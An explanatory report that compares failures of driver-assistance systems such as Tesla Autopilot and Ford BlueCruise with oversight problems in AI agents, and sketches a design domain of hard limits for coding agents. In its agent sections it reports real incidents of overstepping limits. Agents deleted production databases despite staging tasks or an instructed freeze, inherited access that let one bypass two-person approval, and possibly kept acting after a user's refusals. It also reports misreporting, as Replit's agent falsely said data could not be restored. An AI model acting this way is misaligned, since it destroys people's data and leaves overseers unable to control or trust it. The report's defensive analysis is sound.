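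The comparison is weak evidence of whether the setting works. Twenty crashes is a small number, and a share of crashes isn't a crash rate. NHTSA also defines this type of crash as one in which Autosteer cancels and the cruise control stays on, which shouldn't happen with the new setting, so those five drivers presumably didn't have it on. Their crashes are evidence against making the fix optional, but they don't show how much it helps drivers who use it. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of cars with the setting on, which would help answer that.

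### BlueCruise's two modes

BlueCruise gives drivers more to keep track of because its two modes work in different places and require different things of the driver. The car shows a different icon for each mode.

| | Hands-free | Hands-required |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps | No restriction by road type |
| How the car checks the driver | Gaze | Gaze and torque on the wheel |
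| First warning for hands off the wheel | Not applicable | After 15 seconds without torque |
| Highest cruise speed | 80 mph | 113 mph |

The car can change modes without the driver choosing to. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, the system switches to hands-required mode, so someone who speeds up to pass a truck may have to put their hands back on the wheel. Closed or narrowed lanes in a work zone also typically disengage or restrict hands-free driving. These changes are at least in the safer direction, since the driver has to do more.

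The San Antonio driver's trip shows how often the mode can change. Ford's data cover about 10 minutes of it, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time, the car switched repeatedly between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice, when it went from hands-free to hands-required mode, it displayed an alert to hold the wheel and detected the driver's hands within 2 seconds. Two responses by one driver are slim evidence, but they suggest that alerts work well when they specify an action. There is no sign that he was confused about the mode when he crashed. The car was in hands-free mode, and he told police that BlueCruise was on.

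The icons distinguish only between BlueCruise's hands-free and hands-on modes. In either mode, automatic emergency braking may be on or off, and so may a version of the cruise control that adjusts to the speed limit, which makes eight combinations. NTSB investigators could not always reconstruct the combination afterwards, because none of the car's recorders store whether the speed-limit function was on.

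### A limit that no icon shows

The San Antonio driver would not have learned about the cruise control's 65 mph cutoff for stationary vehicles from knowing which mode was active or from reading the manual.

This was ignorance of a limit, not mode confusion. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether reading the display correctly would have corrected the mistake. A Tesla driver who saw the gray icon would have known that the car was no longer steering, but a Ford driver could not have learned about the cutoff from the BlueCruise icon. Better displays help with mode confusion, while ignorance of a limit calls for telling drivers about the limit or designing it out of the system.

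In practice, a limit like this works much like a hidden mode. At 64 mph the cruise control can brake for a stopped car, and at 66 mph it won't, though the driver sees the same icon at both speeds. Ford could make the cutoff visible, but drivers would soon stop noticing a warning that was always on when they drove on fast highways. The NTSB wants the US Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that set maximum speeds for these systems based on what they can do. A 65 mph maximum would remove the hidden change, though it would also make BlueCruise much less attractive on highways with a 70 mph speed limit.

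### What users of agents must keep track of

The cockpit research dealt with trained operators of machines that did a fixed job. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many people who use agents are untrained and give them open-ended tasks in ordinary language. These users also have to keep track of several modes, sometimes with no icon to show which one is active.

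Some agents can draft a plan without changing anything, and a user may believe an agent is only planning when it is acting. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby. He expected a list of options, but the agent bought a dozen eggs for about $31 and charged his card.

Users also need to know whether the agent will ask before it acts. *Let the Agent Do It* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. One participant was debugging with OpenAI's Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the participant refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The participant thought it had found a way around the refusals. The paper notes that it may have found another method that its permissions allowed, but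 the participant had no way to tell. An "ask first" setting usually covers only certain kinds of action, so the agent may still be acting when no prompts appear.

Knowing what an agent is doing gets harder when software decides which actions need approval. In a comparison of five commercial agents cited by Salerno and colleagues, Michael and Roesner found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a language model, with limited transparency. Under the automated option, an hour without approval requests could mean that the agent did nothing risky or that the model approved everything.

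Test and live systems are just as easy to confuse. An agent built on the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine job for a company called PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It had an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but the token also allowed it to delete live data. Although its task was in staging, the agent used the token to delete the production database.

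Permissions can also spread or outlast their purpose. A large job may involve sub-agents, which the main agent starts and directs. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said of sub-agents' actions and instructions that "you can't really perceive that". Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer. A user who grants broader permission in the morning may have forgotten it by the afternoon.

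### Thin evidence of mode confusion in agents

None of these incidents is a clear case of someone misreading an agent's mode and causing harm. Mode confusion is a mistake that a look at the settings would correct, and most of these incidents are closer to ignorance of a limit. The Codex user knew the mode but may have misunderstood what it covered. An accurate status display for the PocketOS task could have read "staging", so checking it might not have helped. The published accounts don't establish what the engineer in the Kiro case believed. Forgetting a session-long approval would be true mode confusion, but that is a plausible example, not a documented incident.

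Perhaps the closest case is from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's database. The founder had told the agent that a freeze on changes was in force, and so had good reason to think the system was locked. But the software had no locked mode, and the freeze was only an instruction that the agent could fail to follow.

Public databases can't show whether mode confusion is rare. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, none of which is mode confusion. The closest, "limited visibility", covers 38 incidents in which users could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. They also found that reports rarely describe approval requirements or background activity consistently enough to analyze.

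*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources did not establish whether any safeguard had held or failed. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of the records. Only 25 of these involved a system that needed approval for consequential actions, and 23 of those 25 were research demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures rather than failures or attacks in actual use.

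People's own accounts are not much help either, because a person with a false belief about the mode would report no confusion. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, yet almost half of the people the researchers interviewed described partial understanding or none. Researchers would learn more by interrupting people while they work, asking what the agent can do at that moment without approval, and comparing the answers with the actual settings.

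### Design remedies

Designers can reduce the number of modes, as Tesla did with its one-pull setting. For agents, this conflicts with what many users want. In the same survey, 56% asked for finer control over permissions or resources, which means more settings to remember. A sensible compromise is to let people set detailed limits once for each project and keep them fixed while a task runs. The office manager could decide in advance that the agent may read invoices but never change them, and would then only have to keep track of whether it can send email without asking. No study described here tests that arrangement.

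Showing users which mode is active is easy and worthwhile, but the accidental overrides suggest that designers shouldn't rely on it alone. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. That display should come from the software that enforces the permissions, because a language model can be wrong about its own access. For example, Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. Designers should also keep the display short. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes read less of an agent's reasoning, or skipped it, because of limited time, fatigue or too much information.

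The user should have to notice when the mode changes. Tesla's newer setting slows the car, and the equivalent for an agent is to stop working until the user confirms the change. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents faced with manipulative websites, recommends an explicit handover of control instead of a simple toggle. OpenAI's Operator has a similar feature called watch mode. On sensitive pages, such as email or banking sites, it requires the user's direct supervision and stops taking its regular screenshots, much as BlueCruise switches to hands-required mode. But *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that frequent switches interrupt the work and a user required to watch may still be distracted.

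Safe defaults matter most when users are wrong about the mode, because the two mistakes have very different consequences. A manager who wrongly believes that the agent sends email freely leaves a draft waiting for approval, but if the manager expects it to ask first and it doesn't, a customer gets a message nobody has read. Approvals should therefore expire when a task ends, and sub-agents should start with fewer permissions than the agent that created them. Credentials for a test system should not work on the live one. The PocketOS and Kiro cases support these rules, since narrowing the token or withholding the engineer's access from the agent would have blocked the damaging step.

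Asking for approval by default does not always stop an agent from overstepping. In an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. When they could set standing rules, they mostly chose "ask". Yet people explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped, even though they knew it was waiting for their decision.

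## Use outside the conditions a system was designed for

Displays and approval prompts work only if a person pays attention to them. The NTSB has also pressed carmakers to build in limits that keep a system within the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain, without relying on anyone's attention. A carmaker can mark the edge of that domain with a warning in the manual, a map of permitted roads, or software that detects when conditions have become too bad, but drivers have crashed despite all three.

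### Two trucks in Florida

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston at 74 mph with Autopilot on. An oncoming truck turned left across its path toward a side road. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

Highway 27A has four lanes and a median, but vehicles can cross it at ordinary intersections. Tesla meant Autosteer for roads that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but its manual said so rather unclearly. The NTSB quotes one warning that Autosteer is "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", which a driver could reasonably take to include US Highway 27A. Another sentence mentions entry and exit ramps. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contain 16 warnings and 4 cautions, so an owner could easily have forgotten either sentence.

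The NTSB calls such warnings soft constraints, and calls the limits that software imposes hard constraints. One of the Williston car's hard constraints, Autopilot's maximum speed, depended on the road. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used State Road 24, which has two lanes and no divider. Tesla's software classed that road as "non-preferred" and limited Autopilot to 5 mph over the speed limit. It classed Highway 27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph.

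Tesla therefore already had a map and a rule that used it. But the rule limited only speed, and it depended on whether the road had a center divider rather than on whether other traffic could cross, which was the criterion in the manual. A median separates oncoming traffic, but a truck can still turn through a gap in it.

The Delray Beach crash, nearly three years later, was much the same. Before dawn on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was doing 69 mph in a 55 mph zone on US 441 when a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway at about 11 mph. The NTSB counted 34 side roads and private driveways in the 5 miles of highway around that spot. The manual ruled out use on roads with cross traffic, but the software would run on any road with adequate lane markings.

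The driver had turned on Autosteer 9.9 seconds before impact. At his speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds, so Autopilot's check on the driver had no effect. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate either. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed them to respond to crossing traffic. If the car had prevented him from turning on Autosteer, the driver would have had to steer, which might have kept his eyes on the road, though he could still have used the cruise control.

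NHTSA later reviewed a third fatal crash of this kind, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Tesla Model Y traveling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the trailer in time to avoid it.

A rule limiting Autopilot to certain types of road would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, because the Tesla was on a freeway, the kind of road the manual recommended. Autopilot steered the car into the gore area, where it hit a crash attenuator, a device meant to cushion impacts with the end of a barrier. The NTSB still listed risk assessment of the operational design domain among the safety issues in that case. "Limited-access highways" is a very broad category that includes places with exits, worn lane lines and stopped emergency vehicles, such as the parked fire truck at Culver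 City.

### Who decides where the system may run

Tesla never officially replied to the NTSB's request for such limits, but during the Mountain View investigation it told the agency that "operational design domain limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems". It reasoned that the driver decides where to use the system, and that Autopilot is safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stays attentive.

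Tesla's argument has some basis in the SAE scale, which makes a Level 2 driver responsible for whatever the system misses. In principle, a perfectly attentive driver could supervise a poor system anywhere. But a driver has to intervene more often when the system is poorly suited to the road, and Tesla's argument depends on attention that was missing in both Florida crashes. The driver also knows less than Tesla does about what the sensors can detect. The NTSB pointed out that Level 2 systems could already identify the type of road they were on, as the Williston car did.

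NHTSA declined to check for such limits in advance but said it would use its powers if it found a pattern of safety defects. Waiting for evidence lets a regulator avoid imposing a badly designed rule on a new technology, and a rule based only on road type would not have covered the Mountain View crash. But the NTSB adopted its recommendations in September 2017, and Tesla did not file the Autopilot recall until December 2023, more than six years later.

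### Ford's Blue Zones

Ford uses a map to restrict hands-free BlueCruise to what it calls Blue Zones, which are limited-access highways with detailed mapping, suitable lane widths and no sharp curves. Neither Florida road would qualify, because neither has limited access.

However, the Blue Zone map restricts only where drivers may let go of the wheel. The automation can still run elsewhere, even on a highway full of driveways, if drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Autopilot had the same requirement, and its record isn't encouraging, though Ford can argue that a driver with both hands on the wheel is better prepared.

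The Philadelphia crash happened inside a Blue Zone on Interstate 95. The speed limit there was normally 55 mph, but a work zone had lowered it to 45, and the Ford was going 72. Unlike a closed or narrowed lane, a lower speed limit alone has no effect on hands-free driving.

Ford had a cruise control function that could have helped by adjusting the car's speed to the limit, which it gets from road signs and map data. But BlueCruise works without this function, and drivers can set it to go up to 20 mph over the limit, which would be 65 mph in that work zone. The car's recorders don't show what part the function played, though a speed of 72 mph would be within the 20 mph tolerance if the function was still using a limit of 55 mph.

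The NTSB named Ford's poor integration of speed management with BlueCruise as a contributing factor. It found that at 45 mph, the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. A car at 72 mph also has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 45 mph.

Drivers can also use BlueCruise after switching off automatic emergency braking, which turns back on the next time they start the car. The NTSB called this a deficiency, though it did not name it as a cause of either Ford crash. It asked Ford to allow BlueCruise in new vehicles to operate only when the braking is on, and to set speed tolerances that curb excessive speeding. Ford had enforced one condition, the type of road, but left the driver to manage others that were just as important on the night of the crash.

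### Wet roads, glare and fog

In its detailed review of 446 Autopilot crashes, NHTSA found 53 (12%) in which a car using Autosteer lost traction, for example on a wet road. The car generally left its lane almost at once and often hit a barrier. These crashes caused three injuries and no deaths. Tesla's manual advised against using Autopilot in bad weather with poor visibility, but a road can stay slippery long after the rain has stopped and visibility has improved. A map can't show whether a road is wet, so to limit the system to suitable conditions, the car would have to judge the road surface, or at least slow down whenever the wipers were running.

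NHTSA's current investigation of Full Self-Driving (EA26002) concerns how the system detects bad conditions. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It added software, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to recognize when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The alleged defect is that this software fails to do so in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Ordinary rain and darkness don't count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

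NHTSA opened the case after four reported crashes. When it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had nine crashes and planned to analyze six more incidents. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

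The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying these crashes consistently, and the agency thinks some went unreported as a result. The agency's case depends less on the number of crashes than on what they have in common. A driver can see fog but can't tell how much it impairs the cameras, and low sun may impair a camera more than it does a person wearing sunglasses.

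Tesla has changed the software, starting work on an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025, Tesla announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

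Another change in 2024 weakened the warning. According to NHTSA's July 2026 letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency asked why. One possible reason is false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the danger is rare.

Suppose glare or fog blinds the cameras for 1 minute in every 1,000. A detector catches 90% of those minutes but also goes off in 1% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it gives 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore an alert that was wrong more than nine times out of ten. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the blinded minutes. No threshold fully solves this problem, because the detector relies on the same cameras that the glare or fog is blinding.

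Tesla has not publicly explained the change, and the investigation is still open. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until September 23 to answer eight of the questions, including those about individual crashes and driver alerts. NHTSA had not announced a recall by early December 2026. In its letter, NHTSA also asks about Tesla's public statements, including one by Elon Musk that the system "can operate in all conditions", which gives drivers no limits on when to use it.

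### Can a general-purpose agent have a design domain?

A car's design domain is a short list of conditions its maker can measure, such as road type, speed and weather. An agent's developer has no such list. The request "Clean up the old records" is harmless in a folder of drafts but could be ruinous in a customer database. People also give agents jobs the developer never thought of, which is a large part of agents' appeal. A list of approved tasks would be either too short to be useful or too vague to enforce.

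This objection seems right about tasks. But an agent can affect the world only through its tools and credentials, and whoever sets it up can limit both. An agent that can't reach the live customer database can't delete it, no matter what the user asks for or how badly the model misinterprets the request.

Limiting an agent's access caps the damage from bad work but doesn't improve the work. A car's design domain, such as a Blue Zone, is also supposed to mark where the system works well. To say where an agent works well, its developer would need test results for particular kinds of job. These might show, for example, that the agent is reliable only in projects where automated tests cover the code it is changing. Such information would be useful, but it would need constant updating because models change every few months, while limits on access can stay the same.

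### A design domain for a coding agent

For example, a small company that runs an online shop might want an agent to fix bugs in the shop's software. The domain below is invented, and the exact numbers matter less than having something other than the model enforce each limit.

| Condition | Inside the domain | What enforces it | At the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Edit files, run tests, propose a change for review | The agent runs on an isolated machine with no tool for putting code into live use | The call fails and the log records it |
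| Credentials | One key that can write only to the agent's own branch of the code | The code host issues the key for this task and cancels it afterward | The host refuses the request |
| Data | A test database of invented customers | The network blocks any connection to the live database | The connection fails |
| Reversibility | Only changes that the company can undo by discarding the agent's copy | The original code and its backups are on a system the agent can't reach | The agent describes the step and leaves it to a person |
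| Spending | $20 per task for the model and computing | A cap on the account | The session saves its work and ends |
| Time | 2 hours | A timer outside the agent | The session saves its work and ends |

The isolated machine matters because coding agents usually have a command line, a single tool that can do almost anything. An agent can easily get around a list of forbidden commands, often by accident, since there are many ways to delete a file. A more reliable approach is to let the agent run any command, but on a machine where no command can do much harm.

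The limits on an agent also affect one another. An agent that can read customer records and send data to any website can leak those records, even if each permission looked reasonable when granted. That risk is absent here because the test database contains only invented customers. An agent that needs real records should have much narrower access to the internet, just as BlueCruise arguably should not run at highway speed with its emergency braking off.

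The last column of the table needs as much care as the others. When a driver ignored every warning, the Autopilot version in the Williston car would slow to a full stop in its lane and turn on the hazard lights. That is better than driving on with nobody in charge, but both BlueCruise drivers hit cars that were stopped in a traffic lane. Stopping can also cause harm when an agent is halfway through reorganizing a database, because the shop's software may be unable to read a mix of the old and new layouts. In this domain, the damage would be limited to the test copy. On a live system, the agent should make such changes as a single transaction, which either finishes completely or has no effect.

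Blocked connections can also reveal a problem with an agent. One may result from an ordinary mistake, but five in a row suggest that the agent has misunderstood the job or is looking for a way around the limit. The company could then end the session and have someone read the log. This form of degradation detection relies on the machine's records and doesn't need the model to recognize that it is confused.

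### Testing it against real deletions

Replit's agent deleted the founder Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, during a freeze that existed only as an instruction. An instruction to an agent is a soft constraint, like the warnings in Tesla's manual, and the agent had the access to break it. The data limit in the table would have prevented the loss, because the agent could not have connected to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion should never have been possible and that the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

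Lemkin also reported that the agent told him the data could not be restored, but that the restore function worked when he tried it. A company therefore shouldn't rely on an agent to judge which of its own actions can be undone. The company should keep backups where the agent can't reach them and practice restoring them.

The PocketOS case is harder because a design domain written beforehand might well have been wrong. Its credentials row might have read "web domains only", when the agent's token could also delete live data. Tesla's road map had a similar flaw: the software applied its rule correctly, but "preferred" did not mean what a driver would need it to mean. Somebody has to test a token to find out what it can do. The company could have used it to try to delete a throwaway database on the same account. This is a small version of what the NTSB wanted from NHTSA, a way to verify that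 a limit exists.

In another case from July 2025, the agent stayed within the area where it had permission to work. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent he was trying out, to move his files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent went ahead without checking. On his Windows computer, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before it. Limits on tools, credentials, spending and time would not have stopped the agent, because it was allowed to move those files. Only the reversibility limit would have helped, because the agent would have overwritten copies instead of the originals.

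This domain would also exclude the access Amazon's Kiro inherited from an engineer, since the agent would have had its own credentials with narrow permissions. As Kiro's case shows, though, an agent confined to a test copy can't fix bugs that exist only in live systems. A company could define a second domain for that work, in which the agent reads the live system's logs and proposes a command, and an engineer decides whether to run it. That would bring back the weaknesses of human approval, but for far fewer actions.

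None of these cases shows how much useful work the same limits would have blocked. If the limits block a lot, people will loosen them. An engineer who is tired of copying commands by hand can paste in a more powerful key in a few seconds, just as Ford's customers can set their cruise control 20 mph over the speed limit. The company can make that harder by keeping powerful keys off the machines where people run agents and by requiring a second person to approve any wider access. It should also look at which limits its engineers keep asking to loosen, because some of those limits will be in the wrong place.

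## Product names and marketing claims

A driver usually hears a system's name, and may see it advertised, before reading any warning about its limits. Regulators and lawyers for crash victims argue that this first impression can contribute to a crash. The argument has three steps:

1. A name or advertisement leads people to expect more of a system than it can do.
2. People who expect more of the system watch it less closely.
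3. People who watch it less closely miss hazards and crash.

The crash investigations support the third step well. It is less certain how much product names and advertising add to drivers' inattention, because most of the evidence comes from surveys and small experiments.

### What people infer from a name

When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it criticized the name because it thought "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control and may invite too much trust. Other carmakers generally use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which suggest that driver and machine work together. NHTSA gave no data on this point. Tesla kept using the name for about two years after the Autopilot recall.

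Survey evidence supports the agency's view. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Interviewers gave each driver two of five Level 2 system names, chosen at random, without mentioning the carmaker or describing the system. About 800 people judged each name. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of drivers asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

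The survey respondents were guessing from a word or two, and some guessed too cautiously. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, yet no more than a third of respondents thought doing so would be safe. The survey is good evidence that a name affects the first guess of people who don't know the system, but much weaker evidence about owners, who can learn from driving the car.

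Results from owners are different. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPilot Assist. If names were the main influence, Autopilot users should have been the most comfortable. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which probably influences them more than its name does, although people who want a self-driving car may also be more likely to choose a Cadillac or Tesla.

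### The same car under two names

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) describes an on-road experiment in which researchers trained 90 drivers to use Super Cruise without telling them its real name. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasized what the system could do and how much work it saved. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasized its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials contained the same basic safety information. Each person then used the system for about 35 minutes on a Maryland highway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

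The figures on eating and phone use below come from Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities to users, AAA finds*.

| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 42% | 11% |
| Would feel more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| Would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
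| Knew, after the drive, that the system does not respond to vehicles beside the car | 44% | 84% |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |

After training, 88 of the 90 drivers understood that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. The AutonoDrive group still overestimated the car. Before the drive, the researchers described eight situations, and in every one this group was more confident than the DriveAssist group that the system would avoid a collision.

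After the drive, the groups differed on only three of the eight. The gap narrowed mainly because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident, and some of that confidence was misplaced. The share who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%. The cautious name and training did not stop drivers from becoming overconfident after half an hour in which little went wrong.

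The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis of the training together. Also, Super Cruise permits hands-off driving, so the time with hands off the wheel shows trust rather than neglect.

### From trust to inattention

Once during the drive, the car beeped, flashed a red light on the steering wheel and handed back control without advance notice. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% took more than 5 seconds to take hold of the wheel, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. This difference may be due to chance, because the groups did not differ significantly on the 4-second limit the researchers had chosen in advance.

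Singer and Jenness also describe a German simulator study by Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) that tested more of the argument. Participants read an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust in the automation. Those whose introduction promoted trust spent more time looking away from the road, responded more slowly to urgent takeover requests, and were more likely to crash. This is the best evidence that a description alone can make people supervise worse. But the simulated car was at Level 3, where drivers are allowed to look away, and the researchers wrote the introductions to change trust.

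Exaggerated expectations don't always last. Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people an accurate, flattering or overly negative description of adaptive cruise control, then had them drive a simulator three times over six weeks. The groups' beliefs converged toward the truth, and those who had read the flattering version ended up trusting the system least. In a later study of 15 drivers on real roads, Beggiato and others (2015) found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. Experience therefore corrects beliefs about common problems, but a stopped car in a highway lane is rare, so drivers can go on believing for years that the system will handle it.

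No study here follows drivers from an advertisement to a crash. The two BlueCruise crashes also show that drivers can rely too much on a system without an exaggerated name, since the NTSB found overreliance in both, and the San Antonio driver understood what his system could do. Comparing crashes before and after a name change would help, but Tesla's recent change is a poor test because the product changed along with the name. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada in January 2026.

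### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles licenses carmakers and dealers, which gives it unusual power over their advertising. It accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with the claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and sided with the department. Electrek reported that she called Tesla's use of "Autopilot" part of "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading ambiguity, and "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

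The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department had adopted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to correct its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that the company would keep both licenses. By then, Tesla had renamed its other system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

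Tesla is also suing to overturn the ruling. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the DMV has no evidence that California consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings that the features need constant supervision. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, wrote that a poll by Tesla's own expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names.

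The judge had decided that the department did not need evidence that any particular advertisement had deceived or harmed anyone. This rule makes sense for a regulator that wants to act before people get hurt. But it meant the case resolved only whether Tesla's language was misleading under California law, not whether it had made anyone drive worse.

### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury heard a case about a crash in Key Largo on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

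The plaintiffs alleged that McGee had relied on Autopilot to slow or stop for objects in his way. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that the manual and on-screen prompts had told him to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

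In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which also records a business coalition's July 9 brief against the verdict. On the same day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

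The verdict shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the carmaker warned the driver and the driver was plainly careless. It doesn't show how much the product's name influenced the jurors. The claims concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, and jurors could have blamed Tesla for either without giving the name any weight.

### NHTSA's questions about 15 statements

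NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla, part of its investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, lists 15 examples of the company's marketing. For each, the agency asks whether the example matches what Tesla designed the system to do, and whether it matches what the system has done in testing or use. It also asks whether the example implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla has revised it or plans to.

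Some of the examples are vague, such as the slogan "Drives for You" on Tesla's website, which has a smaller-print footnote about required supervision. Others are harder to defend. When a driver asked on X whether he could text while using version 14.2.1, Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also shared a video in which a driver makes espresso, leans the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach, and says, "I think I can even take a nap". In another post, Tesla cited the miles its cars had driven as proof that the system can react safely to any strange situation, "no matter how rare".

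The agency had objected before. In May 2024, an NHTSA official emailed Tesla asking it to "revisit its communications", Krisher reported for the Associated Press in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*. In its 2026 letter, the agency goes further and asks for evidence. Tesla must list every way it tells customers about the system's limits in poor visibility and provide its own assessment of how well customers understand them. If Tesla has studied this, its answers could be more informative than anything published so far, because they would cover people who own the product.

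### "It's in the manual"

Tesla has made much the same defense in all these disputes. In the Benavides case, according to Fortune (2025), the company said it expects customers to follow the warnings in the car, the instructions in the manual and the law.

Tesla's defense is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. Nearly everyone in the Maryland experiment knew they had to pay attention, whichever product name they had learned, and Tesla owners have probably seen that instruction many times. Tesla would have a good answer if the only problem were that drivers didn't know the rule.

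But drivers also need a realistic idea of how often the system will fail to understand how much the rule matters. The AutonoDrive group's idea of this was less realistic, even though they had received the same safety information. A warning is also less convincing when the company contradicts it. A driver who reads a general instruction to stay attentive, and then sees the chief executive tell someone that texting is sometimes fine, could reasonably conclude that the instruction is there to protect the company legally.

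### How developers describe agents

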